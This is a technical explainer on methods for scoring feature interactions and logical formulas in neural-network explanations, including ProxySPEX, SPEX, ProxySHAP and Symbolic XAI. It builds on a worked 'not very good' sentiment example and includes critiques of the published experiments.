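Part of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier form. An AND of three words has no effect unless all three are present, yet it has equal coefficients for all eight subsets and a direct subset rate of 100%. The finding suggests that these networks behave more like sums of ANDs and ORs than like parities, but it does not show that the parts of a phrase matter on their own.

Decision trees suit this kind of structure because they build a combination one feature at a time. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and then trains boosted trees to predict the outputs. Boosted trees are a sequence of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They serve as a proxy for the model because they take little compute to run and their Fourier coefficients can be computed exactly.

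A single tree for "not very good" shows how the extraction works. It splits on "not" and then on "good", and ignores "very". Its four leaves hold average scores:

- −2 with both words
- −1 with only "not"
- 3.5 with only "good"
- 0 with neither

On the side where "not" is present, the average of the two leaves is −1.5 and half the difference that "good" makes is −0.5. On the other side, both numbers are 1.75. We average each number across the two sides to get the coefficients of the terms without "not", and take half the difference to get those of the terms with "not". The constant is (−1.5 + 1.75)/2 = 0.125 and "good" gets (−0.5 + 1.75)/2 = 0.625. "Not" gets (−1.5 − 1.75)/2 = −1.625, and the pair gets (−0.5 − 1.75)/2 = −1.125. These are the four coefficients in the earlier table, computed from a tree that has no split on "very".

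ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from many trees, then keeps the largest sums. In the sentiment and captioning tasks, about 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. A final regression adjusts their values if doing so improves the fit.

Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matches SPEX's R² with about a tenth of the model runs. The speedup was smaller because training the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast for DistilBERT and five times as fast for CLIP, a larger model that matches images with captions. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15–25% higher than a first-order LASSO fit's. The budgets ranged from 2 to 8 times n · log₂(n) runs, or about 4,900 to 19,700 for a 300-word review. Removing the features that ProxySPEX ranked highest changed the model's output over 20% more than removing those that LASSO ranked highest.

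ProxySPEX gives up some generality for this speed. In a simulation with ten random five-feature parities and no smaller effects, the boosted trees fitted poorly. No single split reduces the error of a pure parity, so error reduction can't identify which feature to split on first. SPEX decodes each coefficient directly, so it doesn't depend on effects from smaller subsets.

### What the user receives

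Either method outputs a list of feature subsets with a signed number for each. For one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences, the largest third-order interaction that SPEX returned consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

To test this more widely, Kang, Butler and colleagues took the ten largest interactions for each question and calculated what share of the sentences in each interaction annotators had marked. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at every number of model runs. However, an interaction containing only one marked sentence gets full credit, so the score measures whether a method finds relevant sentences but not whether it finds the right combinations. Sanchez and Yu (2026) make a related criticism in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, that the annotations are a flat set, which is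 a poor match for interactions. Yu is also a co-author of SPEX and ProxySPEX.

The other example is an altered trolley problem. In the usual puzzle, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people and pulling a lever would divert it. In the altered version, the trolley is heading away from them, and pulling the lever may cause strain because you have not stretched. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever.

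SHAP gave the most negative values to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang, Butler and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. The interaction fits that explanation, but it would also fit a model that gets the trolley's direction wrong. Rewriting the problem without those four words would help show which explanation is right.

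A similar check was possible for a small Llama model, which answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative first-order values to many words in the final sentence, which was about stretching, and found a strong interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%, although its content should make the correct answer easier to find. SPEX had therefore identified a real cause of error, but most of the errors remained.

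Such a list is hard to read. A coefficient for five features describes how the score depends on whether an odd or even number of those five words is missing, and people rarely think about sentences that way. Converting it into AND terms makes each entry easier to read but can turn one coefficient into 31 terms and a constant. Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to parse than first-order scores. Sanchez and Yu judge that complex combinations of words "remain difficult to interpret for researchers", and give SPEX their lowest grade for whether different users would understand its output in the same way.

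### Newer search methods

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) keeps the boosted trees but skips the Fourier step. The number of Fourier coefficients in a tree can grow as 4^d with its depth d, so ProxySPEX has to discard many of them. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, calculates each interaction score directly from the leaves, in time proportional to the size of the trees. It can also estimate interactions in the proxy's errors and add them as a correction.

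Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude, and it handled more than 1,000 features. The correction helps mainly with fewer than 30 features. For interactions of order k among n features, its variance can grow as n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs, so third-order interactions among 100 features would require far more than 10,000 runs. Some of the tabular tests may favour ProxySHAP because the models being explained were boosted trees themselves, but it also did well on language models, image models and graph networks.

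*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses ProxySPEX for the narrower purpose of estimating Shapley values. Even-order coefficients do not affect these values, so the method selects the large odd-order coefficients from the trees and fits only those to the model's outputs.

*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) returns to AND terms and presents an algorithm that chooses each mask based on earlier results. Masking a group of features removes every term that involves any of them, so the change in the output equals the total of those terms. If the total is zero, the algorithm discards those terms. Otherwise it splits them into smaller groups until each contains one term. For s nonzero terms with at most d features each, this takes on the order of s · d · log(n/d) runs, close to the theoretical minimum.

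The method assumes that nonzero terms never cancel within a group. In "not very good", the two nonzero terms that involve "very" do cancel, so an algorithm that began by masking "very" would discard both. It would also miss any one of ten redundant complaints. Erginbas and colleagues tested the method on networks such as digital circuits and metabolic pathways, where the task is to count connections and cancellation is less of a problem.

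Each leaf of the trees inside ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP is a formula built from AND and NOT, because an input reaches the leaf only if certain features are present and certain others are missing. In the small tree above, the leaf with the score of 3.5 is "good" AND NOT "not". Both methods break these formulas up into scores for subsets, which are harder to read. Keeping the formulas whole would still leave too many to read, since ProxySPEX fits at least 500 trees to a single input and each tree has its own leaves.

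## How is a logical formula given a relevance score?

Symbolic XAI gives each formula as a whole a single number, its relevance. To score "good" AND NOT "not", it adds up the interaction terms whose subsets contain "good" but not "not". In "not very good", these terms are 3 for "good" alone and 1 for "very" and "good" together, so the formula scores 4.

For any formula q, the rule is:

A(q) = sum over all subsets L of η(L) · λ(L, q) · μ(L)

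The filter λ(L, q) is 1 if the formula is true on L and 0 if it is false. The list of these values for all subsets is the formula's filter vector. The factor η(L) is a weight that stays at 1 until overlapping formulas make other values useful.

### Filter vectors

Schnake and colleagues build filter vectors from three definitions:

- The presence of a set S is true on L if L contains at least one feature of S.
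- The absence of S, written NOT S, is true on L if L contains no feature of S.
- AND multiplies two filter vectors entry by entry, so the result is 1 only where both are 1.

Since AND and NOT can express every logical relation, these definitions cover all formulas.

The set {not, good} counts as present when at least one of its words is present, so its presence means "not" OR "good" and has a relevance score of −2. This differs from the interaction term of "not" and "good", which belongs to the two words jointly and is −4.

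The table shows the filter vectors of four formulas. The last one, "neither", stands for NOT "not" AND NOT "good".

| Subset L | μ(L) | "not" AND "good" | "good" AND NOT "not" | "not" AND NOT "good" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| not | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| very | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| good | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| not, very | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not, good | −4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
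| very, good | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| not, very, good | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | −2 | −5 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

In each row, exactly one of the four formulas has a 1, so every term counts once and the scores add up to the prediction of −2. "Good" contributes 4 when "not" is absent, "not" contributes −1 when "good" is absent, and the combination contributes −5.

None of the four formulas contains "very", so each score includes terms with and without that word. A longer formula can separate them. For example, "not" AND "good" AND NOT "very" is true only on {not, good}, so its score is that set's interaction term, −4. A formula that specifies whether every feature is present or absent selects a single term. Shorter formulas combine these terms, and two words always give four cases, however long the review is.

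Schnake, Jafari and colleagues (2025) published the framework in the journal *Information Fusion*, after releasing a preprint in 2024. Both versions use the same scoring rule. The preprint's abstract contrasts the framework with heatmaps, and the published abstract adds a contrast with rule-based explanations, which are expressive but often fail to match the model's behaviour or require a model that is self-explanatory by design. The chemistry examples also differ between the versions. The code that Schnake and colleagues released for the published figures covers mutagenicity (whether a molecule causes mutations) in the main text and a molecular-dynamics simulation in an appendix.

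### Scoring a formula with a few model runs

Going through all 2^n terms to compute the scores would take as much computation as producing the full list. With weights of 1, another method takes much less.

The formula NOT S is true on exactly those subsets that lie within the rest of the input. The terms within any subset add up to its masked output, so if N is the set of all features:

A(NOT S) = f(N without S)

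One model run therefore gives the score of an absence. The presence of S selects all the other terms, so its score is the remainder of the prediction:

A(S) = f(N) − f(N without S)

For AND, we can write the filter of each present feature as 1 minus the filter of its absence. For features a and b, the product is

(1 − λ(NOT a)) · (1 − λ(NOT b)) = 1 − λ(NOT a) − λ(NOT b) + λ(NOT a) · λ(NOT b)

The last product is the filter for the absence of both features. Replacing each filter with its score gives:

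A(a AND b) = f(N) − f(N without a) − f(N without b) + f(N without a and b)

For "not" AND "good", the four masked outputs are −2 for the full phrase, 4 for "very good", −1 for "not very" and 0 for "very". The score is −2 − 4 + 1 + 0 = −5, as in the table.

Each additional present feature adds one bracket, which doubles the number of products after multiplying out. An AND of k present features therefore needs 2^k masked outputs. Absent features do not increase this number, because the analyst masks them in every run. For "good" AND NOT "not", the word "not" is masked in both runs, and the score is f(very, good) − f(very) = 4 − 0 = 4. The table compares the masked outputs that several formulas need.

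| Formula | Masked outputs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NOT "not" | f(very, good) | 4 |
| "not" | f(N) − f(very, good) | −6 |
| "not" OR "good" | f(N) − f(very) | −2 |
| "good" AND NOT "not" | f(very, good) − f(very) | 4 |
| "not" AND "good" | f(N) − f(very, good) − f(not, very) + f(very) | −5 |

In a review of a thousand words, scoring the AND of two words still takes four runs instead of 2^1000. Scoring an AND of ten words takes 1,024 runs.

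An OR takes even less computation because calculating the presence of a set requires only two runs, however large the set is. In the review with ten complaints, the OR of all ten scores 1 − 0 = 1, so a single number replaces the 1,023 interaction terms.

Some formulas still take a lot of computation to score. Any formula that mentions m features needs at most 2^m masked outputs, however many features the input has, because the features it doesn't mention can stay in place. But an exclusive OR of ten features still needs 1,023.

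These sums were already known in game theory. *Faith-Shap* (2022) calls the marginal interaction of a set of features in the presence of other features the discrete derivative. An AND score is the discrete derivative with all the remaining features present, except those the formula excludes. *Bi-capacities* (2007) calls the score of a plain AND the co-Möbius transform, and notes that it is called the "commonality function" in Dempster-Shafer theory. Symbolic XAI adds a logical language for choosing which terms to sum.

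The shortcut also changes the model's inputs. Low-order interaction terms use nearly empty inputs, whereas an AND of two words uses the complete review and versions missing one or two words, which are much closer to ordinary text. Random errors still grow with the number of masked outputs, so an AND of ten words is as sensitive to noise as an order-ten term.

Nearly complete inputs can hide a rule. Each of the ten complaints still scores zero, and so does the AND of any two. The OR of all ten reveals the rule, but an analyst has to know which words to include. Finding good formulas automatically is a separate problem.

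### The same rule for walks

When the terms come from walks through the network instead of masking, the subset relevance R(S) replaces f(S). R(S) is the total score of all walks that never leave S. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) restate the scores in this form in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*. The score for the presence of S is the total over all walks that visit S at least once, and the score for NOT S is the total over those that never do. The score for an AND of two sets is the total over walks that visit both. Each R value takes one message-passing calculation, so the number of calculations equals the number of masked outputs above.

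A walk can visit a set without staying inside it. If the R values equal the masked outputs of the worked example, the walks that stay on "good" add up to 3, while all the walks that visit "good", including those it shares with "not", add up to −1. If a tool reports "the relevance of good" without specifying which total it uses, the score could be positive or negative.

### A feature alone and in context

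Two formulas can separate what a group of features does alone from what it does together with the rest of the input. Let S be the group and O all the other features. The first formula, the presence of S, includes every term that involves the group, while the second, S AND NOT O, includes only the terms that lie entirely within the group.

With weights of 1, the score of S is f(N) − f(O), and the score of S AND NOT O is f(S). Subtracting the second from the first gives f(N) − f(O) − f(S), which is the score of S AND O. The word "good" scores −1 in context and 3 alone, so the terms it shares with the other two words total −4.

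Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, applied this comparison to models that identify cell types from gene activity. Biologists use marker genes to recognise cell types, but some closely related types of T cell (a kind of immune cell) have marker genes in common. The researchers explained the difference between a model's scores for two related types to find out whether a shared marker could still help the model tell them apart.

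Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested four pairs of cell types, where the two types in each pair share two markers. They used two models and included only cells that the models had classified correctly. The markers alone scored close to zero. In the context of the other genes, their scores varied much more and often favoured one cell type. The researchers conclude that the markers provide little evidence on their own and become informative mainly through interactions. For the pair that shares the markers CCL5 and GZMA, the classifier based on a language model gave scores in context that favoured the cell type in which these markers occurred more often.

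However, one of the models received 1,000 genes per cell, so two genes are a very small part of its input. Many other pairs might also score near zero alone and vary widely in context, because the score in context includes every interaction with the remaining genes. Repeating the comparison with randomly chosen pairs would show how much of the difference is specific to the markers.

### Weights for overlapping formulas

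The four formulas about "not" and "good" never overlap, so their scores add up to the prediction. Most sets of formulas do overlap, so adding their scores counts shared terms more than once. For example, with weights of 1, the scores of "not", "very" and "good" equal their occlusion scores, which add up to −7 instead of −2.

To avoid this, an analyst can choose the set of formulas in advance and split each term equally among the formulas that are true on its subset. If Q is the chosen set, the weight is:

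η(L) = 1 / (number of formulas in Q that are true on L)

If no formula is true on L, the weight does not matter, because the term does not enter any score. Schnake and colleagues prove a conservation lemma for formula scores: with suitable weights, the scores add up to the prediction as long as the formulas cover the terms. Here this means that every subset with a nonzero term makes at least one formula in Q true. The proof takes two lines:

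sum of A(q) over all q in Q = sum over L of μ(L) · η(L) · (number of formulas true on L)

= sum over L of μ(L) = f(N)

The first line collects all the shares of each term, and in the second line the weight cancels the number of formulas.

Shapley values are a special case. If Q contains one formula for each feature, stating that the feature is present, then exactly |L| formulas are true on a subset L. The weight is 1/|L|, which gives the equal shares of Harsanyi's rule.

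Other sets of formulas give different scores for the same model and phrase. In the table, a dash means the formula is not in the set.

| Formulas in the set | "not" | "very" | "good" | "not" AND "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not"; "good" | −3.5 | – | 1.5 | – | −2 |
| "not"; "very"; "good" | −3.33 | 0.17 | 1.17 | – | −2 |
| "not"; "good"; "not" AND "good" | −2.67 | – | 2.33 | −1.67 | −2 |

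"Not" AND "good" scores −5 with weights of 1 but only −1.67 in the last row of the table, because it shares its terms with the formulas for "not" and "good". If the analyst also adds "good" AND "not", which means the same thing, each version scores −1.25. The word "good" scores −1 with weights of 1, because deleting it from the phrase raises the output by 1, but its score is positive in every row of the table.

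A weighted score therefore describes a formula's share within a particular list, so scores from different lists are not comparable. Anyone who publishes such scores should also publish the complete list of formulas. Setting every weight to 1 avoids this dependence, and an analyst can check the resulting scores with a few model runs, but the scores no longer add up to a fixed total.

A set of formulas that never overlap and together cover every subset has both advantages, because exactly one formula is true on each subset and all the weights are 1. The four cases for "not" and "good" are such a set. But describing every combination of m features takes 2^m formulas, so this works only for a few features at a time.

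The weights can also increase the number of masked outputs the calculation needs. If the formulas in Q mention m features in total, the weight of a subset depends only on which of those features it contains, so 2^m masked outputs are enough to score every formula in Q. The pair of formulas in the first row of the table needs four, however long the review is. Exact Shapley values involve a formula for every feature, so this method needs all 2^n masked outputs to compute them.

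Another set of weights gives the Shapley interaction index, a common score for a group of features. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) expresses this index as a sum of the terms of all sets that contain the group, with each term divided by one more than the number of extra features in its set. The index therefore uses the same filter vector as an AND. For "not" and "good", the index is −4 − 1/2 = −4.5, between the interaction term of −4 and the AND score of −5. All three numbers come from the same masked outputs and differ only in how much of the three-word term they include.

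### What a score means

The rule tests a formula on the subset that belongs to each term, not on the whole input, so a formula that is false for the input can still be relevant to the explanation. For example, "good" AND NOT "not" scores 4 even though it is false for the phrase "not very good", which contains both words.

With masked outputs and weights of 1, the 4 is how much "good" raises the score when "not" is missing and "very" is present. *Towards understanding the logical reasoning of AI models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where the framework was developed, interprets this kind of score in the same way, as the contribution "good" would have had without "not". (Its example explains a negative rating, so the signs are reversed.) This interpretation is less secure for scores from walks, because they divide up the calculation for the complete phrase and the network never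 runs without "not".

The score of a formula that contains only absences is the output that remains after the deletion, measured from the fully masked input. NOT "good" scores −1 because the output without "good" is −1. This score is not the effect of deleting "good", which raises the output from −2 to −1. The score of "good" is the change that the word makes, which is also −1 here, and the two scores add up to the prediction of −2. A bar chart that shows presences and absences side by side can lead readers to compare output levels with changes in output.

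Xiong and colleagues describe relevance as a signed measure, which adds up over separate parts like a probability but can be negative. They scale the total to 1. Dividing the four scores in the worked example by the prediction of −2 gives 2.5 for "not" AND "good", −2 for "good" AND NOT "not", 0.5 for "not" AND NOT "good", and 0 for the case with neither word. These add up to 1, but they are not probabilities, because a probability can't be negative or greater than 1.

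Adding a condition to a formula can also increase its score, which is impossible for a probability. "Good" scores −1, while "good" AND NOT "not" scores 4, because the stricter formula leaves out the negative terms that "good" shares with "not". A general formula can therefore have a small score even when more specific ones have large scores with opposite signs.

Nor does a large AND score prove that two features need each other. BIFOLD explains a positive score for "not" AND "good" by saying that the words must occur together to produce the contribution. That is a fair description when neither word has an effect alone, but two complaints that duplicate each other also have a nonzero AND score. The other formulas in the set help to tell these cases apart:

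| Pattern | A AND B | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either feature is enough | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B switches A off | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same AND score but differ in whether B has an effect when A is absent. An explanation that lists only the ANDs would leave out this difference.

Combining formulas with OR can produce scores that are hard to interpret. Even a formula that describes a model perfectly can have a score that matches none of the model's outputs. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two features, A and B, is present, and 0 otherwise. The formulas A AND NOT B and B AND NOT A each score 1. Joining them with OR describes the model exactly but scores 2, because the score adds the effect of A without B to the effect of B without A, and these two situations can't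 occur at the same time. If a model outputs 1 when an odd number of ten features are present, and 0 otherwise, the formula for its rule selects only the positive terms and scores 14,762.

Formulas with the same meaning have the same filter vector, so with fixed weights they get the same score. For example, "not" OR "good" and NOT (NOT "not" AND NOT "good") both score −2. An analyst can therefore choose the wording that is easiest to read without changing the explanation.

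This equivalence follows formal logic, which sometimes differs from everyday language. Formally, "if 'not' is present, then 'good' is absent" means NOT ("not" AND "good"), which is also true whenever "not" is missing. Its score is 3, the sum of 4 from subsets without "not" and −1 from subsets with it. The score is therefore a poor guide to what happens when "not" is present, which is the situation the sentence seems to describe. In a rule such as "if 'good' is present and 'not' is absent, the rating rises", the formula should cover only the condition, while the score measures the effect on the rating.

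A formula can also score high without being informative. For example, "good" OR NOT "good" is true on every subset, so with weights of 1 its score equals the complete prediction, −2. Its score would equal the complete prediction of any other model too.

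## How is the formula that best summarises a prediction chosen?

An analyst who suspects that a model relies on negation can score the formula "not" AND "good" with four model runs. Without such a suspicion, the analyst first has to find a formula worth scoring, so Schnake and colleagues add a search for the formula that best summarises the prediction.

There are far more candidate formulas than interaction terms. Two formulas mean the same thing if they have the same filter vector, so we only need to count filter vectors. With n features, a filter vector has 2^n entries, each 0 or 1, which gives 2^(2^n) possible vectors. That is 256 for three features, 65,536 for four, about 4.3 billion for five, and a 309-digit number for ten.

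Most of these formulas are also too long to read easily. A formula over ten features is written with 15 symbols (ten feature names, three connectives and two brackets), and these symbols form fewer than 2^1020 strings of length 255 or less. Since ten features have 2^1024 filter vectors, at least 15 out of every 16 vectors need a formula of 256 symbols or more.

### Matching formulas to terms

The search of Schnake and colleagues chooses the formula whose filter vector correlates best with the interaction terms. A formula does well if it is true on subsets with large positive terms and false on the rest. Let w(L) be a weight for each subset, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let λ be the formula's filter vector. The weighted correlation is then:

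mean(x) = sum over L of w(L) · x(L)

cov(x, y) = sum over L of w(L) · (x(L) − mean(x)) · (y(L) − mean(y))

corr(λ, μ) = cov(λ, μ) / √(cov(λ, λ) · cov(μ, μ))

These weights determine how much each subset matters to the comparison. They are separate from the weights η(L), which divide a term among overlapping formulas.

Because a filter vector contains only ones and zeros, the correlation simplifies. If p is the total weight of the subsets on which the formula is true, it equals

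√(p(1 − p)) · (average term where true − average term where false) / (standard deviation of the terms)

The square root is largest when p is one half, so a formula that is almost always true or almost always false needs a bigger difference between the two averages to get the same correlation.

BIFOLD explains "not very good" as a negative rating, so this example reverses the signs of the terms. They become 1 for "not", −3 for "good", 4 for "not" and "good", −1 for "very" and "good", and 1 for the full phrase. The terms for the other three subsets, including the empty one, are zero. With equal weights, the eight terms have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1.85.

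| Formula | True subsets | Average where true | Average where false | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 4 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.67 |
| "good" | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "good" AND NOT "not" | 2 | −2 | 1 | −0.70 |
| "not" AND "good" | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.70 |
| "not" AND "good" AND NOT "very" | 1 | 4 | −0.29 | 0.76 |

The formula in the last row has the highest correlation, 0.76. But it is true only on {not, good}, so it just identifies the largest term, which readers could find by scanning the list. It is also false for the phrase it is supposed to summarise, since "not very good" contains "very".

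### Why the search reduces to sorting

This result holds beyond the example. If all weights are equal, formulas that are true on exactly k subsets all have the same p, so their correlations differ only in the sum of the terms on the subsets where each formula is true. That sum is highest when the formula is true on the subsets with the k largest terms. Such a formula always exists, because every filter vector belongs to some formula.

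To find the best formula overall, it is therefore enough to sort the terms and try each cut-off. For three features this means seven candidates instead of 254. (The formulas that are always true or always false have no defined correlation.)

| True subsets | Sum of their terms | Correlation | A formula that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.76 | "not" AND "good" AND NOT "very" |
| 2 | 5 | 0.70 | "not" AND "good" |
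| 3 | 6 | 0.73 | "not" AND ("good" OR NOT "very") |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | "not" |
| 5 | 6 | 0.66 | "not" OR NOT ("very" OR "good") |
| 6 | 6 | 0.70 | "not" OR NOT "good" |
| 7 | 5 | 0.66 | NOT ("good" AND NOT "not" AND NOT "very") |

Unequal weights can move the cut-off, but the best formula still consists of all the terms above some value, which follows from a convexity argument. If the formula can take any form, the search is equivalent to keeping the largest terms, with the cut-off chosen by correlation instead of by hand. Logic is needed only afterwards, to write the selected subsets as a formula.

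### From a filter vector to a short formula

Engineers who design digital circuits face the same task, which they call Boolean minimisation. They have a table showing when an output should be on, and want the shortest formula that matches the table. Willard Quine and Edward McCluskey developed a standard method for this in the 1950s.

The filter vector with six true subsets in the table above is false only on {good} and {very, good}. To find its formula, the method first writes one AND for each true subset, containing every word, with NOT before the absent ones. If two ANDs differ only in whether one word is present, that word doesn't affect the result, so the method merges them into one AND without it. For example, "not" AND "very" AND "good" merges with "not" AND NOT "very" AND "good" to give "not" AND "good". Merging continues in the same way until no more terms can merge. Here this leaves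 "not" and NOT "good". Each covers four of the six subsets and together they cover all six, so the result is "not" OR NOT "good".

With more features, merging usually leaves more pieces than necessary, and it is hard to choose the fewest that still cover every true subset. Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues prove in *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table* that finding the smallest OR of ANDs is NP-complete even when the complete table is given. No known algorithm is guaranteed to solve such problems in time polynomial in the size of the input, and here the input doubles in size with each added feature.

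Finding a nearly shortest formula is also hard. Under a common assumption about NP problems, *Hardness of Minimizing and Learning DNF Expressions* (2008) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a formula within a factor of d^(1−ε) of the minimum length, where d is the number of features and ε is any small positive constant. Both results concern the worst case, and an exact search is usually practical for a handful of features.

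The shortest formula may not be unique either. For example, suppose a filter vector is true when some, but not all, of A, B and C are present. One shortest formula for it is (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT C) OR (C AND NOT A), and another is (B AND NOT A) OR (C AND NOT B) OR (A AND NOT C). The two formulas mean the same thing, but a reader could easily take them for opposite strategies.

### Limits on what a formula may look like

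Schnake and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by restricting the search in advance. For text, they build formulas from runs of consecutive words, use each word at most once and allow at most two ANDs. A run, like any other set of words, counts as present if at least one of its words is present.

These limits keep the number of candidates manageable. If each run can also be negated, there are at most 40 formulas for three words and about 837,000 for twenty. The count grows roughly with the sixth power of the sentence length rather than exponentially. Scoring the candidates still requires interaction terms, which is why their order is capped at four.

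So the limits, not the correlation, make a formula readable. In a three-word phrase the limits are too loose to help, because "not" AND "good" AND NOT "very" satisfies all of them. Allowing only one AND excludes that formula, but then "not" AND "good" ties for first place with "not" AND NOT "very" at 0.70, because "not" alone and the full phrase both have a term of 1. A person would probably accept "not" AND "good" as a summary of the phrase and reject the other. The correlation doesn't distinguish them, so a tool that prints only the top formula should also print the formulas that scored close to it.

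Single terms are still possible in longer sentences if runs can have any length. An analyst can require one word and exclude everything before it and everything after it. The resulting formula uses two ANDs and is true on only one subset.

### Sentences with "but"

The main language test of the search uses sentences of the form "A but B", such as "the plot is thin but the acting is superb". The part after "but" usually decides whether the sentence is positive or negative, so the search has a plausible strategy to find.

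Schnake and colleagues ran the search on 36 of these sentences. They report that 83.9% of the best formulas include words of B and 93.5% exclude words of A. Neither percentage is possible with 36 formulas, but 26 and 29 out of 31 would give these figures, so some sentences may be missing from the count. When they then gave the model only the B part of 410 sentences, its accuracy was 84.39%, compared with 84.63% for the complete sentences.

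On 410 sentences, that difference is one correct answer, 346 instead of 347. This is good evidence that B contains nearly all the information the model needs to perform as well as it does. The evidence agrees with the formulas but comes from a separate test, which ran the model on shortened inputs and used no interaction terms.

It is weaker evidence that the model ignores A, because the model could get different sentences wrong in the two tests even if its accuracy is nearly the same. With two possible labels, 63 errors in one test and 64 in the other could mean as many as 127 changed answers. Counting how often the answer stayed the same would measure the model's reliance on B directly.

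The experiment also does not settle what role "but" plays, because a model that gives more weight to the end of a sentence would produce similar results. Rewriting the sentences as "although A, B" and "B, although A" would help separate these explanations, since the main clause appears in both positions. Swapping the two halves of the original sentences would not, because the part after "but" would still come last.

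The percentages for the formulas need to be compared with chance. In a sentence with four words on each side of "but", a single random word comes from B half the time, while three words picked at random include at least one from B 93% of the time. So how impressive 83.9% is depends on how many words the formulas mention. The sample is also small. If the total was 31, the 95% confidence interval for the 83.9% figure runs from about 67% to 93%.

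### Correlating with outputs instead of terms

In the worked example, the search picks out a single term because it compares formulas with the interaction terms. It could instead compare them with the masked outputs. With the signs reversed, these are 0 for the empty input, 1 for "not", 0 for "very", −3 for "good", 1 for "not very", 2 for "not good", −4 for "very good" and 2 for the full phrase.

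The sorting argument applies here too, so we only need to check the cut-offs. The best formula is now "not" OR NOT "good", with a correlation of 0.93. It is false only on "good" and "very good"; the average output is −3.5 on those two and 1 on the other six. This means the model's rating is positive only when "good" appears without "not", which is close to how a person would describe negation. The formula is also true for the phrase itself.

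The same formula reached only 0.70 against the interaction terms, because an effect that persists as words are added shows up in many masked outputs but in few terms. A formula that describes such an effect is true on many subsets, most of which have small or zero terms.

One objection to fitting a formula to masked outputs is that it comes closer to imitating the network than explaining it. BIFOLD distinguishes Symbolic XAI from systems of IF-THEN rules that imitate a network's decisions without revealing how it works. This distinction matters little for terms computed by masking, because the terms and the outputs contain the same information. It matters more for terms from walks, which come from inside the network. Another objection is that the formula can become long when the outputs follow no simple pattern.

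### Other measures of fit

Researchers who label individual neurons also compare a list of numbers with a list of ones and zeros. The numbers are a neuron's activations on many inputs, and the ones mark the inputs that contain a concept such as "dog". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures of how well two such lists match.

Two tests start with a concept that fits a neuron well and damage its list. The first removes half of the ones at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds ones at random until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (IoU) and the area under the precision-recall curve did so reliably. On neurons whose function was already known, correlation ranked first on average.

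The difference between the average activation with and without the concept failed the test for narrow concepts. Correlation is this difference multiplied by √(p(1 − p)) and divided by a constant, where p is the fraction of inputs in which the concept is present. The square root lowers the score of concepts that are too narrow.

In "not very good", that penalty was too weak to stop a formula with one true subset from scoring highest. Cosine similarity chooses the same formula, which scores 0.76, against 0.67 for "not" AND "good". IoU divides the number of subsets in both lists by the number in at least one, so an analyst must first decide which terms count as large. If terms of 1 or more count, "not" AND ("good" OR NOT "very") is a perfect match. If only terms above 1 count, the formula that is true only for the largest term scores highest again.

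The neuron tests are evidence that correlation can identify a good label among plausible ones. They are weaker evidence that it works in a search through every possible formula, where nothing prevents a candidate from fitting one extreme value.

### How much accuracy a short formula costs

A single formula divides the subsets into two groups, so it can account only for the difference between their averages. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in the terms that this difference explains. It is 45% for "not", 49% for "not" AND "good", and 58% for the best formula. No formula of any length can exceed 58% here, because the terms include a large positive value, a large negative one and several in between.

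Using two formulas raises this limit. The formulas ("not" AND "good") and ("good" AND NOT "not") together divide the subsets into three groups, with average terms of 2.5, −2 and 0.25. This explains 74% of the variation, although each formula has only one AND. Two short formulas can therefore be easier to read and more accurate than the best single formula.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Using Expressive Boolean Formulas* describes two ways to balance accuracy against length when training a classifier that is a single formula. An analyst can set how much score to give up for each unit of complexity removed, or set a maximum complexity and find the best formula within it.

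Penalising complexity and capping it can lead to different formulas. If complexity is the number of words in the formula, the best correlations in the example are 0.67 for one word, 0.70 for two and 0.76 for three. With a penalty below 0.045 per word, the three-word formula is chosen. With a higher penalty, "not" is chosen. No value of the penalty selects "not" AND "good", because adding a second word raises the correlation less than adding a third. With a maximum of two words, "not" AND "good" ties for best with "not" AND NOT "very".

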